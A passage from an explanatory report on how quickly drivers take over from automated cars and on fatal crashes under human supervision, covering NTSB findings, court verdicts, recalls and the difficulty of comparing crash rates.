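| Hearing an alarm, instead of only seeing one | 1.41 seconds shorter | Five or fewer experiments |

These results support the Law Commissions' distinction between phones and built-in screens. At 70 mph, a car travels about 42 metres in the extra time associated with a handheld device, compared with 9 metres for a visual task that leaves the hands free. Part of the delay is the time people take to move their arms back to the controls. Zhang and colleagues recommended that drivers not use handheld devices if takeovers could be urgent, and suggested mounted displays as a safer alternative.

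The size of the phone effect is less certain than it appears in the table. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between all 129 experiments, a handheld device raised a typical takeover time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. By either estimate, the average person would still take over well within ten seconds.

The case for the ban therefore rests more on very late responses. Conditions with longer average response times usually had more variation too, so holding a device probably makes very late responses more common. Holding a paperback probably does too, although the Commissions did not propose to ban it.

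Talking seems to matter less. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task took over in an average of 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation changed the averages by less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level, for both young and older drivers. A user-in-charge chatting on an empty motorway may take over faster than one doing nothing in dense traffic.

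### Tiredness and sleep

Drivers waiting to take over may also become tired, especially if they have nothing to do. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues gave 56 BMW employees two simulated motorway rides of about half an hour each. They spent one ride watching a screen for a particular letter, with a new letter every 10 to 15 seconds, and the other answering quiz questions. After 25 minutes, they had to take over because of either a crash ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

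The letter task made people sleepier by their own account, and their eyes were closed for more of the time, but the quiz had neither effect. Yet how quickly and how well they took over did not differ significantly between the two tasks. Faced with the crash, they took 2.65 seconds on average after the letter task and 3.14 after the quiz. For the sensor failure, the times were 2.47 and 2.31 seconds, respectively. One collision occurred after each task.

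The result suggests that a loud alarm can get a quick response from someone who is moderately tired. But the experiment could have missed a slowing of roughly half a second, because each combination of task and event involved only about half of the participants and their times varied widely. Jarosch and colleagues thought that longer rides might reveal an effect. Fatigue may also impair awareness more than it slows responses. *Supervising the self-driving car* (2019), an early report on another simulator experiment, tentatively supports the idea that passive fatigue worsens awareness after a takeover request.

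This tiredness also appears outside simulators. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded the brain activity of 23 people in a prototype on a German test track. Each spent 17 minutes driving manually, 17 supervising a Level 2 system and 17 in a Level 3 car that would alert them before they had to take over. They felt sleepier at Level 3 than when driving manually, and their brain recordings were consistent with this. The researchers did not measure takeovers. The participants also had nothing else to do, and the quiz result suggests that an activity might have kept them more alert.

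The extra 1.19 seconds for people with closed eyes comes from very few experiments, and it is a poor guide to how long a sleeping driver needs, because a person resting with closed eyes can still listen and think. Someone asleep has to wake, remember that they are in a moving car and then begin the steps that an alert person begins at once. Zhang and colleagues named a sleeping driver as an example of the extreme delays that can cause crashes and that averages do not capture.

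The ban on sleeping is therefore much more cautious than the closed-eyes figure alone would justify, but that figure is a poor reason to relax it. To show that ten seconds is enough for a sleeper to take over safely, a manufacturer would need to wake people from real sleep many times and test how well they drove afterwards, as well as how soon they touched the wheel.

### Traffic, hazards and signs of readiness

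Two recent simulator experiments examined road demands and the driver's state together. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 people take over in nine situations, with a seven-second warning before a crash site. The road had 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each takeover, they did one of three versions of a memory task, in which they watched a box move around a screen and pressed a button when it returned to a specified earlier position.

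An analysis of 466 takeovers compared situational awareness with spare capacity, the difference between what a driver feels able to do and what the situation demands. Drivers responded faster when they were more aware of the situation, particularly when the response was reflexive. Spare capacity better predicted how well they drove and how they rated the takeover.

This may explain why a quick response can still be a poor one. A driver may see the obstacle immediately but have too much to deal with to change lanes smoothly. The evidence is limited because participants rated their awareness and capacity after each takeover, so a bad takeover could have lowered their ratings, rather than low awareness or capacity causing the bad takeover. The researchers also measured eye movements, which avoid that problem but are a less direct measure of understanding.

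In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) compared how drivers took over for a pedestrian in the road and for a stationary crash. Drivers either had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover most. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for the pedestrian, and dealt with the crash faster and more steadily. The conversation and memory task had smaller effects on how they controlled the car.

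Azimi's team also recorded heart rate, sweating and brain activity to look for signs of readiness. These measures varied less consistently with the tasks than driving performance did with the hazards. Even a sensor that detected whether a driver was calm and alert would not show how hard the next few seconds would be. The study provides little evidence about phone use because its conversation and memory tasks left drivers' eyes and hands largely free.

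If the time needed depends this much on the road, no single warning time will suit every takeover. Liang and colleagues conclude in their review that the car should predict how long the person will need and add a buffer. From a selection of experiments, they calculated that takeovers took 2.65 seconds on average, and that the warning times researchers recommended included an average buffer of 6 seconds. By these averages, most of the recommended warning time is for what happens after the driver first touches the controls.

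A warning time that adapts to the driver would be harder to regulate than a fixed one. The car would have to predict how quickly the person would respond before it sounded the alarm, and an error would be most dangerous for someone unusually slow. A fixed minimum with extra time for difficult situations avoids part of that risk, but the car can give the extra time only if it detects the difficulty early enough.

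### Simulators, expected alarms and young volunteers

Almost all of these times come from simulators. Of the 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, only five used a real car. People may hurry less when there is no real danger. The comparisons between tasks may still hold on the road even if the exact times do not.

Takeover times are shorter in the available road data. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, with company averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But manufacturers' test drivers normally watch the road and expect to intervene, so these figures probably apply more to drivers who are supervising the car than to someone who has been watching a film.

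Repeated alarms are likely to make laboratory results look better than everyday performance. Eriksson and Stanton issued takeover requests every 30 to 45 seconds. In the 2025 experiment, each person took over nine times, always within a minute of the start of a session. A real user-in-charge might hear the alarm once a month, after 40 uneventful minutes. The one-second improvement from the first takeover to the second suggests how much recent practice could help.

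Many volunteers were also young or unusually familiar with cars. Gold's participants were about 28 years old on average and Jarosch's about 30, and all of them worked for BMW. The 2025 experiment admitted only people who could drive without glasses. Age alone may matter less than expected, because Zhang and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect on average takeover time, even when people in their twenties were compared with people around 70. Older drivers may compensate by getting less absorbed in other tasks. Zhang and colleagues still recommended testing people over 80, who could affect the slowest takeover times more than the average.

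Missing responses may be the most serious problem for anyone setting a transition period. A participant who does not react before the simulated collision has no takeover time to include in the average, so the mean can look reassuring while leaving out the people for whom the warning failed.

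## Crashes under human supervision and who answered for them

Unlike people in takeover experiments, who act when an alarm sounds, drivers in the crashes below had to notice the danger themselves. Most of what is known about these crashes comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates the causes of accidents and recommends changes. It does not assign fault, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so prosecutors, juries and regulators had to decide who was responsible.

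### Williston and Mountain View

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The NTSB estimated that Brown could have seen the lorry for at least ten seconds, but neither he nor the car braked. The car's collision avoidance system was not designed to recognise vehicles crossing its path. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way, as well as Brown's inattention and overreliance on automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage for so long.

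In March 2018, on a motorway in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered Walter Huang's Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the wedge of road between the main carriageway and an exit. With no car in front, the Tesla sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The steering error began roughly six seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel during that time. Huang, who had a game running on his phone, died. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering and to Huang's failure to respond, and criticised Tesla's monitoring of drivers as ineffective. Huang had already told his family that the car veered towards that barrier.

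NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) groups the Williston crash with a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, because driver inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes of both. The report is mainly about a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the person behind the wheel was an employee whose job was to supervise the car.

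### Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The system did all the driving on an 11-mile loop while Rafaela Vasquez supervised from the driver's seat. Uber's instructions were to keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

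NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's sensor log and a camera that faced Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane | Kept looking down |
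| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside its path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before acting | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looked ahead |
| 0.02 | Was travelling at 39 mph | Began to steer left |

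The car detected Herzberg early but could not predict where she was going. Each time its software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators often encountered people doing so.

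Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. In an emergency, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's standard emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

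Vasquez was therefore the main safeguard. An attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg while rounding the bend before the crash site, but the road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

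The lower figure seems to be an underestimate. It appears to subtract the car's stopping time from the time to impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. Calculated from distance, full braking could have begun as late as about 2.6 seconds after the road straightened.

Video from the car makes the road look very dark, and Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards the site saw a colleague dressed similarly to Herzberg from 194 metres away, although the driver knew where to look.

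Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had logged no input. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the programme and had been checking work messages.

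The crash is better evidence of what happens when people supervise the same machine on the same route many times than of how long a person can keep watching if they try. Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had done so about 50,000 times. The crash is weak evidence of how long attention can last because Vasquez was looking away from early in the trip. NTSB also ruled out fatigue.

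Uber had made Vasquez's job harder and rarely checked whether she was doing it. Until autumn 2017, two employees rode in each car, one to watch the road and the other to log unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. Managers could review video of the operators but seldom did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had never been reprimanded and had won a performance award.

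The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on.

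### San Antonio and Philadelphia

Ford's hands-free BlueCruise has the camera-based driver monitoring that Uber's test car lacked. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles about a week apart, killing three people. According to the NTSB's final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

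In San Antonio, Texas, a Honda had stopped at night in the middle lane of a motorway, possibly because its driver was very drunk. Another driver swerved around it, but a Ford using BlueCruise hit it. The Ford was travelling at 75 mph, and its driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 12 seconds. He was looking at the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. BlueCruise had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash.

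In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked ahead for about one second in total. Ford's software restarted its five-second distraction timer whenever he glanced at the road for a fifth of a second. It classified him as attentive until impact, with medium to high confidence. UN Regulation 171 also allows a look that brief to count as renewed attention, so a European car could have the same weakness.

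The car was also unlikely to stop by itself. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph, because the system might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. Ford did not expect automatic emergency braking to work reliably in these conditions either. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but did not mention the 65 mph limit.

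In Philadelphia, a 23-year-old driver in a Ford hit two stopped cars at about 3:15 in the morning. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. At that speed, a bend in the road left at most about five seconds to see the cars, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A car ahead of the Ford swerved out of the way and may have blocked the view for part of that time. The Ford's recorded data first show a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact.

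The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably from a phone. Ford's camera system could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB also criticised Ford for permitting hands-free driving at such speeds and for letting drivers turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise was on. It recommended that Ford's monitoring system add up short distractions over a longer period.

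Ford emphasised that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. That does not answer NTSB's criticism, which was about how Ford designed the system to work.

### Prosecutions, verdicts and recalls

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges over the Tempe crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, so no jury decided how much responsibility the company bore.

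Prosecutors also charged the driver in Philadelphia with homicide while driving under the influence. The case had no trial date when the NTSB published its findings in March 2026, according to Newsday.

Tesla settled with Huang's family in 2024, just before trial. The following year a Miami jury found the company partly responsible for another Autopilot crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

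According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. It awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and another $200 million to punish the company. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla blamed McGee's negligence, not the car's design. Tesla also pointed out that his foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. A car responding to the accelerator isn't failing in the same way as one that misses an obstacle by itself.

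In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had objected to the jury hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, had turned down a $60 million settlement, and faced dozens of similar cases.

Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.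 On the figures above, that limit would be about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes what it sees as excessive litigation, said in WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

Regulators can act without proving who caused a particular crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, closed its first investigation of Autopilot in January 2017 without finding a defect. A later investigation covered hundreds of crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The recall updated the cars' software to make alerts more prominent and add more checks on drivers. Crashes continued, and in April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate.

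NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024 over crashes in poor visibility, and another a year later over traffic violations such as running red lights. In spring 2026 it also had three investigations pending into Ford's BlueCruise, according to Shepardson, a Reuters journalist. NTSB can only make recommendations, so only NHTSA could require Ford to change its cars.

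### Blaming the person nearest the controls

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

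The Tempe case fits much of this description. Uber removed the second operator, disabled a working braking system and programmed a delay that gave Vasquez no warning. It then relied on her to correct the software's mistakes. The NTSB described these decisions in detail, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

Elish's critics can reply that Vasquez had agreed to watch the road and knew the rules. Uber paid her to supervise the car, trained her to expect people crossing the road and banned phones. She also had more control than the crumple-zone comparison suggests, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg or reduced the force of the impact. Car owners also agree to supervise when they switch on driver assistance. If carmakers always took the blame, drivers would have one less reason to watch the road.

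The disagreement is largely over whether looking away is a choice or a predictable result of the job. NTSB treated it as both, calling Vasquez's 26.5-second look down a clear example of deliberate distraction and describing her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions are compatible, because an operator can be at fault for watching a phone and a company with 254 operators in Tempe can also be at fault for failing to expect that some of them would. A criminal court had to decide only whether Vasquez was guilty, but the Benavides jury could divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer.

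A warning is also a weaker defence for the carmaker if drivers can't reliably follow it. Drivers in the 2018 test-track experiment had heard such a warning, and some still crashed. Advertising can also undermine the warning. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, two-thirds said that advertising overstated what driver assistance could do (Claims Journal). The survey, which a brake manufacturer paid for, recorded specialists' opinions rather than evidence about drivers.

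The San Antonio crash fits Elish's argument better than the Tempe crash does. The driver was using the car's own navigation screen, the monitoring system classified him as attentive, and the manual did not mention that the cruise control would not slow for a stopped car at his speed. He still ignored the clear instruction to keep watching the road. The argument is weakest for the Philadelphia crash, because the driver was drunk and travelling 27 mph over the limit, which would have been dangerous in any car.

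### Whether supervised cars crash less often

Investigations of single crashes can show how supervision fails. In the San Antonio crash, for example, the driver looked away, the monitoring system accepted glances too short to be useful, and the car did not respond to the obstacle. But these investigations can't show how often supervision fails, because the NTSB chooses serious crashes to investigate and nobody investigates the many occasions when a driver corrects the car in time.

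Even the presence of a distracted driver in nearly every case reveals less than it seems to. Suppose drivers are distracted for a share p of the time, and are k times as likely to miss a hazard when distracted. The share of missed hazards that involve distraction is then

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If drivers are distracted 10% of the time and are 20 times as likely to miss a hazard while distracted, distraction will be involved in 69% of missed hazards. An investigator who saw only the crashes might conclude that supervising drivers rarely watch the road, even though in this example they watch it 90% of the time.

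Researchers have to compare crash rates to find out whether supervised cars are safer overall. The insurers' institute IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, have done this with police reports and insurance claims. Their 2024 analyses of BMW and Nissan models found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what simpler safety features already prevented. In 2026, IIHS likewise said it saw no benefit from adaptive cruise control with lane-centring.

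The institute's methods detected the large effect of front crash prevention, so they would probably have detected a similarly large benefit from lane-centring if people used it for much of their driving. They could easily miss a small benefit or a small harm. Claims data also usually show whether a car had the system but not whether it was on.

Manufacturers' figures look much better. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported about one crash per 6.4 million miles with Autopilot, compared with roughly one per million miles for Teslas without it and one per 700,000 miles for American cars in general. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. The table shows how much this can matter, using an invented example in which cars crash once every two million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere.

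| | Share of miles on motorways | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 30% | 645,000 |
| Supervised, equally safe on each type of road | 95% | 1,740,000 |
| Supervised, 20% more crashes on each type of road | 95% | 1,450,000 |

Supervised cars appear more than twice as safe as manual ones even when they crash more often on every type of road. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and driver age, and the apparent advantage shrank considerably. Such adjustments are imperfect because drivers may also turn the system off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, when crashes are more likely.

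Comparing Teslas with all American cars adds other problems. The average vehicle on American roads is nearly 13 years old, according to Motor1, so many lack the emergency braking that comes with a new Tesla. Tesla owners may also differ from other drivers in age, income and driving habits. For its own cars, Tesla counts crashes in which airbags or similar restraints deployed, but its national average comes from crashes reported to the police. Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot avoids most of the differences between cars, but not the differences in where and when people use the system.

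The crash-rate figure in NHTSA's 2017 report on Autopilot is not good evidence that automated steering made Teslas safer. The agency said that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed the feature. Quality Control Systems, a consultancy, later obtained the underlying data and found that many of the cars lacked mileage records for part of the period. Among cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen after installation. That subset was small and perhaps unrepresentative, so the rise does not prove that automated steering caused crashes.

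Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, but they can report only the crashes they know about. NTSB found that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them. The reports also omit the miles driven with the system on, which researchers would need to calculate a crash rate.

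A fairer comparison would count crashes in the same way with the system on and off, using the same model of car, the same roads and similar drivers. Manufacturers hold much of the data this would need. NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify their makers of serious crashes and to record whether the system was on, what alerts it gave and whether it had a fault. In San Antonio, the Ford module should have stored images of the road ahead and the car's detection of the Honda, but it recorded nothing about the crash, and no federal rule required it to.
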